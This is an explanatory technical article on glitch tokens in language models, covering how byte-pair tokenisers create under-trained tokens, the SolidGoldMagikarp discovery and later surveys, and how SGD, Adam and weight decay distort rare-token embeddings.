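# How learned systems fail on rare or unseen inputs, and how to test for it

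## Rare inputs and the discovery of glitch tokens

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. It usually does well on inputs that resemble many of them, but it can behave very strangely on inputs that resemble few or none. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their best-studied failure of this kind is the glitch token, a unit of text in the model's vocabulary that the model cannot repeat, spell or use correctly. Two researchers came across the first known cases in January 2023 while working on something else. Their observations are hard to understand without knowing how a language model's input differs from ordinary text.

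### From text to tokens to predictions

A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single bytes. It uses fixed merge rules and a fixed vocabulary, which is a list that assigns each token a number. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 has 50,257 entries, while a newer OpenAI vocabulary has 201,088, according to the model card for *gpt oss*. A space counts as part of a token, so the same word with and without a space in front can be two different entries.

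For each token number, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token in all later computation. The model doesn't receive the token's letters. GPT-2, for example, receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the number 43,453, which contains no information about spelling. A model can spell a token only if other training text showed how. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the space was removed, because "fortawesome" is a single token.

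The model uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This step also uses an output embedding for each token, which is the same as the input embedding in some models and separate in others. Software then picks the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a notice about a service fault, describes picking tokens as "randomly sampling words based in part on probabilities". A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

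Training works on the same prediction task. At each position in a huge body of text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its loss there is −log p. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers, embeddings included, to bring down the average loss. If one sorts the positions by kind of input, that average is

average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where w is the share of positions belonging to a kind and L is the mean loss on it. Suppose one kind makes up one position in a hundred million, and the model gives the right token one chance in a million there when it could have given it one in two. The loss on that kind goes up by about 13. The average goes up by 0.00000013. Training has almost no reason to fix this.

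Most unusual inputs cause no trouble because they share parts with common ones. A new sentence still consists of familiar tokens, and what the model learned about them elsewhere carries over. This carries over much less to a token's input embedding. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's embedding receives a training signal only when that token occurs in the current batch of text. The most common 1% of tokens account for about 80% of text. On the paper's frequency figures, a training run of 200 billion tokens would contain one of the rarest tokens in its sample about 1,660 times and one of the most common about 1.66 billion times. A token can also be missing from the training text entirely, in which case its embedding never receives this signal.

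*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens early in training and rare ones much later. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small models on sentence pairs such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the sensible sentence. Accuracy was much lower on words that had occurred once in training than on frequent words, and it also varied much more between models on the rare words. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn little about rare words from the data, so that their performance on those words depends mostly on their design.

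### Four situations that look alike

People say "rare" of several quite different situations, and a test that suits one of them can be useless for another.

An input is rare in training when its kind, such as obscure names or technical terms, makes up a very small share of the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents mention it. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern, the paper derives a lower bound on errors from the share of prompts that occur exactly once in the training data.

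An input can also be of a kind that never appeared in training. This is hard for outsiders to confirm because developers rarely publish their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids the problem by testing models on invented concepts, which cannot have been in any training corpus, and finds that models treat them much as they treat rare real ones. The difference between rare and unseen may therefore matter little for invented concepts, but it might matter for a single token, because training provides no examples from which to learn an unseen token's embedding.

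How rare an input is in use depends on who is sending the inputs. Hardly anyone had reason to type " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a chatbot before 2023, but a company with "fortawesome" in a product name or a database field might send that token thousands of times a day, however scarce it was in training. The same model can therefore have a tiny failure rate (the probability that a system fails on an input drawn from some stated population) for the public and a large one for a single customer.

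Finally, an ordinary input may produce a rare output. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had filled about a thousand tokens of its written reasoning with the word "are" during a long session. The user did not know how to reproduce the fault, and the forum's reply called it a known issue also seen in other models. Searching for unusual inputs would probably miss such a fault, so a test should measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to one fixed prompt shows the behaviour. The long session could still have contained something unusual that triggered the fault, however. The cause may also lie outside what the model learned. OpenAI traced its 2024 incident, in which ChatGPT produced nonsense, to software that computed wrong numbers on certain configurations of graphics chips.

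### An accident of clustering

The discovery belongs to Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a method that searches for prompts which make a model give a chosen answer. The method relies on related tokens having embeddings that lie close together. To look into this they ran k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around shared centres, on the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary. Many of the groups made good sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, they kept getting the same handful of strings, and these had nothing to do with the group: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". (Many of the strings turned out to lie near the centre of the entire vocabulary.)

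The researchers found little explanation of the strings through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". It stalled on most of the other strings.

ChatGPT was changing from day to day and offered no temperature control, so the researchers switched to davinci-instruct-beta, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, at temperature 0. They asked it to repeat strings, using twelve wordings of the request. Many answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." In many others, the model substituted a different string. It replaced " DevOnline" with "dog", and "EStreamFrame" with "SpaceEngineers", another string it could not repeat on request. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied, "You're a jerk." It answered one request to repeat " petertodd"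 with a line of hyphenated capitals stating that nothing is fair in this world of madness.

Some answers changed from one attempt to the next, which should not happen at temperature 0. The token " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model assigned several continuations nearly the same probability, so small rounding errors determined which ranked highest.

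Such output is easy to overinterpret. In a comment on the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a reader described giving GPT-3 a list of the strings, presented as a coded language, and getting back a speech from a "powerful being". The commenter then sent nearly the same prompt without the strings, and GPT-3 produced another speech, from a "sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose. The speeches were apparently due mostly to the framing of the prompt.

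The follow-up post also contains a better-controlled comparison, in which three older or openly available models received three worked examples of repeating a string, then a fourth string to repeat.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied the random strings of letters and digits in the nonsense column about as well as English words, though they had very likely never seen those strings before. This is probably because a tokeniser has no single entry for a random string, so it splits the string into short, familiar pieces. The models could handle new text, but they had trouble when a single unfamiliar token stood for the whole string.

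### Screening the whole vocabulary

To find out how many such tokens there were, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They used pattern matching that ignored capitalization and quotation marks to remove every token the model had repeated, which left a few thousand candidates. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the candidates in lists of fifty, which reduced the number to 374.

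They sorted these by hand into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused tokens are mostly word endings. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It readily produced these fragments inside words but tended not to produce them alone. The tokens need not be rare themselves, but they rarely appear without the rest of the word, so completing the word is a fairly sensible repair.

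The weird tokens made up about 0.25% of the vocabulary. This figure is rough because a token that caused odd behavior only in GPT-3 would have dropped out at the ChatGPT stage, and because the discoverers called their working definition of "truly weird" somewhat fuzzy. Two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear both on their list of confused tokens and on the slightly longer list of weird tokens they later published.

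Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that many of the strings seemed to come from the internal systems of online shops, Reddit threads or game log files. The makers of the tokeniser had used scraped web content, but the text for training the models was more carefully selected. If that selection removed the pages containing these strings, the vocabulary would include tokens that rarely appeared in training. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a possible, partial explanation. It did not account for the positions of the tokens' embeddings, or for why the model responded to one token with an insult and to another with a wrong word.

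Later work supports the core of this explanation. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) checked " SolidGoldMagikarp" in several models that share the GPT-2 tokeniser. They confirmed that it was under-trained, meaning that it occurred rarely or never in the training data, in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2 itself. Other organisations had trained GPT-J and Phi-2 on different text. The same token can therefore be well trained in one model and under-trained in another, which suggests that the cause is a mismatch between tokeniser and training data rather than anything peculiar to the string.

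*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) records that the name "glitch token" came out of online discussion of the discovery. The name describes the model's behaviour, which is to fail a simple task on the token, while "under-trained" describes a cause. The word endings above show that a token can be one without being the other.

### After the patch

By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT repeated the strings normally, though the GPT-3 models still misbehaved. A similar problem later appeared in GPT-4, which read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). The token may come from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

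Newer vocabularies also contain glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a sweep of 70,698 entries in the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The model rendered the token "Nameeee" as arrows, emoji or broken characters, and it answered the question "Who is John Nameeee?" with information about John McCain and John the Baptist. Fragments behaved as they had two years earlier. For example, the model turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY".

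In October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported that, for between 11.9% and 19.5% of their vocabulary entries, ten open models failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This definition of a glitch token is far wider than the one used in 2023, so the fiftyfold rise in the reported rate does not mean that the problem has grown by that much. For between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens, the models failed only the counting task.

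They also say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but their evidence for this is weaker. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which sounds closer to the run of "are" than to " SolidGoldMagikarp". For Claude Opus 5 they cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), where the trigger, the phrase "see the below" followed by a dangling dash, consists entirely of common tokens.

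## How a tokeniser creates tokens the model never learned

Most glitch tokens enter the vocabulary through byte-pair encoding (BPE), a counting procedure that Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Nearly all current language models use it to build their vocabulary. BPE repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. It ignores meaning and runs before the model is trained.

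### Byte-pair encoding on a toy corpus

Suppose a tokeniser's entire training data consist of four words: "king" seven times, "rule" six times, "ruling" five times, and "zabu", the name of a busy forum user, nine times. BPE starts from single letters (real tokenisers mostly start from bytes) and counts each pair of adjacent letters within the words. The pairs "i" + "n" and "n" + "g" both occur 12 times, seven times in "king" and five in "ruling". We break the tie by choosing the pair that comes first in the word. BPE then adds "in" to the vocabulary, replaces the two letters with the new token everywhere, and counts again.

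| Step | Merge | Count at that step | New token | Count after step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 12 | in | 0 |
| 2 | in + g | 12 | ing | 0 |
| 3 | r + u | 11 | ru | 0 |
| 4 | ru + l | 11 | rul | 0 |
| 5 | z + a | 9 | za | 0 |
| 6 | za + b | 9 | zab | 0 |
| 7 | zab + u | 9 | zabu | 9 |
| 8 | k + ing | 7 | king | 7 |
| 9 | rul + e | 6 | rule | 6 |
| 10 | rul + ing | 5 | ruling | 5 |

If the developer had stopped after seven merges, the forum user's name would be a single token, but all three English words would still be split into several tokens.

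After ten merges, six of the ten new tokens no longer appear in the tokenised version of the text that produced them. They stay in the vocabulary because the tokeniser replays the merges in order on any new text, and it has to build "zab" before it can build "zabu". One of the six, "ing", will be useful in other words, since "zing" becomes "z" + "ing". But "rul" will mostly appear in typing errors such as "rulin", which becomes "rul" + "in".

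Suppose the developers then train the model on encyclopaedia articles, which often mention kings and rulings but never zabu. The tokeniser never produces the number for "zabu" during training, so the model gets no examples of it as input. When a user later types the name, the tokeniser applies the same merges and gives the model a number that was absent from its training inputs. A tokeniser built on the encyclopaedia would have produced "z", "a", "b" and "u" instead, which the model could probably have copied without trouble.

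Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, reduce the first half of this story to a threshold. A string becomes a token if its count in the tokeniser's data reaches some value θ, which depends on the vocabulary size. The "zabu" fault then has two conditions:

count in the tokeniser's data ≥ θ, and count in the model's data ≈ 0

The threshold is an idealisation because every merge changes the counts that later merges depend on. It fails for fragments such as "rul", whose count was 11 when it entered the vocabulary and zero after the last merge, even though the whole process used only one dataset.

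### Where under-trained tokens come from

The best-known under-trained tokens come from usernames and web-shop code. BPE counts a string's occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so a single prolific poster or page template can make a string frequent enough to become a token. Outsiders can seldom check this, but the tokeniser training data for StarCoder2, a family of programming models from the open BigCode project, are public. Land and Bartolo traced several of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens to single documents. One document repeated filler Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another was a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, which added the token "Ostschwizertütsch" to the vocabulary.

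Careless text processing also leaves untrained tokens in the vocabulary. The Yi 9B model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because a program mishandled the line-break code "\n" and left its "n" attached to the next word. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained, which suggests that the developers removed them from the training text but kept them in the vocabulary.

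Merge fragments like "rul" are much more numerous than usernames. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, find them with two measurements. The first is the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token survives in the finished tokenisation and F₂ is how often a longer token absorbs it. In the toy corpus both "rul" and "ing" have a ratio of zero, so the ratio can't tell a useless fragment from a useful word part. The second measurement is therefore the entropy of the token's neighbours, a number that is high when many different tokens appear next to it. Hardly anything follows " includ" except endings such as "e", "ing" and "ed", whereas "re" can precede almost anything. With cut-offs on both measures, between 4% and 10% of the English tokens in six widely used vocabularies count as fragments, including 10,337 in the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. These figures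 come from a public web corpus, since the real training data are mostly secret, and the cut-offs differ between two families of tokeniser, so they don't say much about which vocabulary is worst.

Most fragments seem to do little damage. Sun and colleagues added errors to 10,000 questions to make fragments appear. For example, "assembly" with an extra "s" splits into "ass" and "sembly". The question-answering score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 1.78 points. It fell by only 0.82 points when they made the tokeniser avoid fragments, so the fragments account for about one point and the errors themselves for the rest. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a post on an AI forum, reports something similar in GPT-2, where some tokens began to glitch below about 15 occurrences. The fragments " practition" and "ortunately" glitched, but most of the other examples did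 not.

Another group comes from the way computers store text. UTF-8, the usual encoding, takes one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic one and three for most Chinese characters. Developers like tokenisers that start from the 256 possible bytes because they can represent any text. However, BPE may merge the last byte of one character with the whole of the next, creating a token that doesn't correspond to readable text. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, counted 1,224 such incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1 and 2,956 in Command-R. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokeniser with fewer entries than Unicode has characters either can't represent some text or can produce invalid byte sequences.

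Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 has 13 tokens that no properly encoded text can train. But if the BPE program starts with only the bytes in its sample, the vocabulary will lack any byte that the sample lacks. This happened to three English-only tokenisers in *TokEval* (2026). StarCoder2 has no token for one legitimate byte and replaces it with the end-of-document marker.

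Some entries in a tokeniser's vocabulary are unreachable, so no text will make the tokeniser produce them. The test is to convert a token to text, tokenise that text, and check whether the result is the same token. Command R has over 1,400 emoji, added by hand, that fail this test. Manual additions are common. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that the first 1,395 merges of Google's Gemma tokeniser all join line breaks, tabs or spaces and appear to be hand-made. Users who only type text can't trigger an unreachable token. The model may still have been trained on such tokens. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of them seem to have occurred in its training data. Land and Bartolo trace part of this to a change in a software library.

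Special tokens are markers that developers add, for example to separate a user's message from the reply, and many are spares for later use. The Jamba model has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Others that ought to be untrained show signs of training, probably because programming guides print them as ordinary text and the tokeniser converts that text into the tokens themselves. A model can also have embeddings that correspond to no token. GPT-J's embedding table has 50,400 rows, of which its tokeniser uses 50,257, according to *gpt-j-6B-ptmap*, a copy of its model card.

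### Same tokeniser, different training data

If a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's causes under-training, models that share a tokeniser but not their training data should differ in how many tokens they failed to learn. Land and Bartolo's survey of open models allows this comparison. For each model, they took the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained and tested them with prompts built to make the model repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

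| Tokeniser | Model | Parameters | Same embedding for input and output | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | yes | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | yes | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | no | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | no | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | no | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | no | 10 / 993 |
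| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | no | 178 / 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser on the Pile, a large public text collection, and trained the model on it too. OLMo's developers reused the tokeniser but trained their model on different data, and OLMo has nearly 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX.

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokeniser and has 200 confirmed tokens, while GPT-NeoX has 10. Neither the Pile nor the GPT-NeoX vocabulary is enough on its own to keep the number low, since GPT-J was trained on the Pile and OLMo uses that vocabulary. Of the three models, only GPT-NeoX has a low number, and its tokeniser matches its training data.

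Nobody designed this comparison as an experiment, though, and the models differ in size and length of training as well as in data. The GPT-2 models use the same embedding for each token in both reading and predicting, so Land and Bartolo had to pick their candidates by a different measurement. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers towards zero during training, affected only the embeddings in use in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but all of them in OLMo v1.7.

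Models in the same family can differ widely in how many under-trained tokens they have. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, though they share a tokeniser and a developer. Command R has 306, and the larger model in its family has 75. Since counts can differ fourfold within a family, the rise from 67 in GPT-2 XL to 103 in Phi-2 is very weak evidence about the effect of training data, and even the threefold gap between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could have some other cause. An 18-fold or 20-fold gap is harder to attribute to other causes. OLmo provides more direct evidence, because its developers supplied the number of times each token occurred in training. The measurements of the embeddings followed those counts closely, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

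### Odd tokens as evidence about training data

A tokeniser's vocabulary reflects the text it was built from, so outsiders can use it to investigate data that a company keeps secret. Rare entries are more informative than common ones, because a token for "the" would exist whichever datasets the developers used. If an obscure string has its own token and appears constantly in one dataset, that dataset may well have supplied the occurrences that made the string frequent enough to enter the vocabulary. Jain and colleagues turn this into a statistical test of whether a tokeniser was trained on a given dataset.

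*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4o, which later models up to GPT-5 also use. Six experts labelled its roughly 1,600 tokens of more than two Chinese characters and judged 773 (46.6%) to be polluted, mostly with online gambling (459) and pornography (219). The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models had 48 polluted tokens, and OpenAI's earlier vocabulary, used for GPT-4, had none.

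GPT-4-turbo also provides a useful control, because it uses the older vocabulary, which splits the same spam phrases into several tokens. It repeated all of them correctly. GPT-4o repeated 54% of them, compared with 96% of normal Chinese tokens. When asked to explain the phrases, GPT-4-turbo scored 14 points lower than on normal tokens and GPT-4o scored 44 points lower. So some of GPT-4o's difficulty in explaining the phrases comes from their obscurity, but most of it seems to come from encoding each phrase as a single token.

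The spam may have come from web pages like one in mC4, a public web corpus. Zhang and colleagues found a gambling phrase 67 times at the top and bottom of this news page, around otherwise normal text. They suspect that the models' first round of training included such phrases but later training did not. This would fit with GPT-4o's tendency to answer one spam token with another, since the model would have learned that they occur together and little else about them.

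They also try to estimate how much of the training data concerns a given subject. BPE adds common strings first, so a token's number roughly indicates its frequency rank, and in most languages a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. From the number of one token, the name of a pornographic actress, they infer that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. This goes further than the evidence allows, because a token's number reflects the tokeniser's data, which can differ from the model's training data. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, was common in the former and almost absent from the latter.

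Finding out which tokens a model learned requires prompting the model itself. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, did this after OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which has essentially the same vocabulary as GPT-5. OpenAI describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Finke picked 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings and prompted several models, four times each, to translate each token and name its language. GPT-5 got some right every time, including the name of a Chinese nationalist website, and never got others right. Since a model isn't given a token's characters, a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. Failure is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a few occurrences may not be enough to learn from.

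Finke also found that the models did better on tokens with more search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site (a rank correlation of 0.45). He notes that this doesn't prove GitHub was the source, because such phrases may be more common everywhere. A commenter objected to Finke's use of embedding size because it depends on many things, including details of training that OpenAI hasn't published. This objection applies much less to the translations than to how Finke chose the tokens.

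One of his examples shows that a model can learn part of what a token means and still be unable to repeat it. He asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

### Tokens that fail only in unlikely pairs

The incomplete tokens described above can cause trouble even when they are well trained. For example, the string "ट能" is a letter from the script used for Hindi followed by a Chinese character, each three bytes long. Qwen2.5's tokeniser puts the first two bytes of the Hindi letter into one token, and its last byte and the whole Chinese character into another. The first token probably appeared often in Hindi training text and the second in Chinese, but the two very likely never appeared side by side. When asked what the string meant, the model treated part of it as a broken symbol.

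Jang and colleagues call these pairs improbable bigrams. To rule out ordinary under-training, they ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by how well trained they appeared and discarded the lower half. They then joined incomplete tokens into pairs that mixed scripts, up to 100 for each of five models, and tested each pair with four prompts that required the model to repeat the string. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model failed on all four prompts. For comparison, they built pairs from complete tokens that appeared about as well trained. The last column of the table shows the results when they split the text at character boundaries before tokenising it.

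| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete pairs | Incomplete pairs, cut differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column matters more than the complete pairs, because Jang and colleagues matched those only for training and didn't require them to mix scripts, which might be hard in itself. Cutting the same text differently removes that worry. It also gives the model a token sequence that the tokeniser would never produce, which should if anything make the task harder, and yet failures almost disappeared in two models. Command-R got slightly worse, for reasons nobody has found. (Its vocabulary is about twice as large as most of the others', which may or may not have something to do with it.)

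A list of bad tokens would miss these failures, since every token in these experiments came from the better-trained half of the vocabulary. There are also many possible pairs, about 71,000 in Llama 3.1 and 1.48 million in Command-R, though many of these would be ordinary text in a single script.

### Would matching the data be enough?

Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser on data that represent the model's training data and are processed in exactly the same way. Judging by GPT-NeoX, this seems to work well against strings like " SolidGoldMagikarp", but it can't remove every unlearned token. In the toy corpus, "rul" and "zab" would still have occurred zero times if the model had trained on exactly the same 27 words as the tokeniser. The confirmed tokens that Land and Bartolo list for GPT-NeoX are all of this type: "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav". Developers can't simply delete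 such tokens, because the tokeniser may need them to build longer ones. Tang and colleagues give the example of "rastructure", which one tokeniser needs to build "Infrastructure".

Matching the tokeniser's training data to the model's doesn't fix the 13 unused bytes or the spare special tokens. It doesn't fix improbable bigrams either, because the text that triggers them is rare in both datasets.

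Even a random sample of the model's training data can produce a token for a rare string if the string is concentrated in one document. Suppose the tokeniser is trained on a random 1% of the model's documents, and a string needs 1,000 occurrences there to become a token. An ordinary string that just reaches this threshold will occur about 100,000 times in the full data. A string that one document repeats 1,000 times, like the filler Latin in StarCoder2, will also become a token if that document is in the sample, but the model will be trained on only those 1,000 occurrences. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any single document can contribute to a pair's count. This would exclude the filler Latin but not a fragment like " affidav", because the full word is common in many documents.

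## How the training procedure distorts what is rarely seen

Training changes a token's output embedding from its random starting values even if the token never occurs in the training text. The model has to give every token in the vocabulary some probability at every position, so each training step adjusts the unused token's output embedding to make the token less likely. The standard training algorithm exaggerates these adjustments. It can also make the model underestimate the probability of tokens that occur only rarely.

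### The push on tokens that never come next

At each position, the model sums up the text so far in a hidden state h, a list of numbers as long as an embedding. Multiplying h entry by entry with a token's output embedding e and adding up the results gives the token's logit z, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Putting this into the loss, −log p for the target (the token that actually comes next), gives

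loss = −z(target) + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The gradient for a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. The second term contributes pᵢ for every token, and the first term contributes −1 for the target alone:

gradient for zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if token i is the target, and pᵢ − 0 if it is not

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second token comes next. The gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. They always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1 and the target subtracts 1.

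The simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every number in the model a little way against its gradient. A setting called the learning rate, η, controls how far. Since the logit is the product of e and h, a token that is not the target changes as follows:

eᵢ ← eᵢ − η pᵢ h

SGD moves a token's output embedding towards the hidden state h when the token is the target, and away from h otherwise. Unused tokens are never the target, so SGD pushes their embeddings away from h at every position. Hidden states differ between contexts, so some of these pushes cancel, but hidden states also tend to share a component, and the pushes add up along that direction. Unused tokens also start with about the same tiny probability, so their embeddings move by similar amounts. The embeddings therefore drift together, which later helps in finding these tokens.

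Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, examined which pushes do the damage to tokens that are rare rather than unused. They split the gradient of a rare token's embedding into three parts: a pull towards contexts where the token comes next, a push away from contexts where a common token comes next, and a push away from contexts where another rare token comes next. They then trained small models with some of these parts switched off. Leaving on the push from common-token contexts made perplexity on rare tokens almost ten times as high. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

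Their remedy, which mainly weakens this push, cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75. Perplexity over all tokens stayed at 15.51, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the improvement.

### What weight decay does to unused input embeddings

If a model keeps its input and output embeddings separate, an unused token's input embedding has a gradient of zero throughout training, but weight decay may still act on it. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every number by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength, on top of the gradient update. With no gradient, only the multiplication remains, and after T steps at a constant learning rate the embedding is

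e(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ e(0) ≈ exp(−ηλT) e(0)

With a learning rate of 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, so the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Its direction stays random. Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of common tokens too, but gradient updates counteract the shrinkage.

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained without weight decay on unused embeddings, so those embeddings would have stayed at their starting values. In models that use the same embedding for input and output, gradient updates from the output side also change the input embedding.

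### Why Adam makes the drift worse

Most developers train language models with Adam, or with AdamW, which is Adam plus the form of weight decay just described. For each number in the model, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it then changes the number by

−η m / √v

The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Parameters with tiny gradients therefore move about as far as those with large ones, which helps the model learn rare words that it would otherwise learn very slowly. A setting called β₂, often 0.95 or 0.999, determines how slowly old gradients fade from v.

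Adam also breaks the balance across the vocabulary. Suppose for simplicity that the logits of the three tokens from before are trained directly. SGD changes them by −0.7η, +0.8η and −0.1η, which sum to zero. On Adam's first step, m and √v have the same size, so the changes are −η, +η and −η, which sum to −η. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a single target, 50,256 logits would go down by η and one would go up by η.

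*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that SGD leaves the average output embedding unchanged, because the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. Adam divides each token's gradient by a different amount, the square root of v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. Its updates therefore generally don't sum to zero, and the average embedding moves. In the paper's measurements during training, v was roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam magnifies the gradients of rare tokens most.

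Their alternative, Coupled Adam, gives all tokens the same v, the average over the vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this cut the length of the average embedding from 2.14 to 0.11 and the test loss from 3.03 to 2.97. The correlation between embedding similarity and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The gain in test loss seems to depend on having enough data, since a model with 760 million parameters trained on only 5 billion tokens did very slightly worse with Coupled Adam.

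In the 125-million-parameter model, rare tokens tended to have longer embeddings under Adam and shorter ones under Coupled Adam. We can therefore infer little about a token's frequency from the length of its embedding unless we know how the model was trained.

### A shift that cancels out

When the average output embedding moves, every logit in a given context changes by the same amount. Softmax is indifferent to this. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the extra factor exp(100) appears both above and below the fraction line. In exact arithmetic, then, the common shift changes no predictions, provided that the model has separate input and output embeddings and no weight decay on the output layer. (The unused tokens' additional movement, beyond what all tokens share, does lower their probability. For tokens that never come next, this is correct.)

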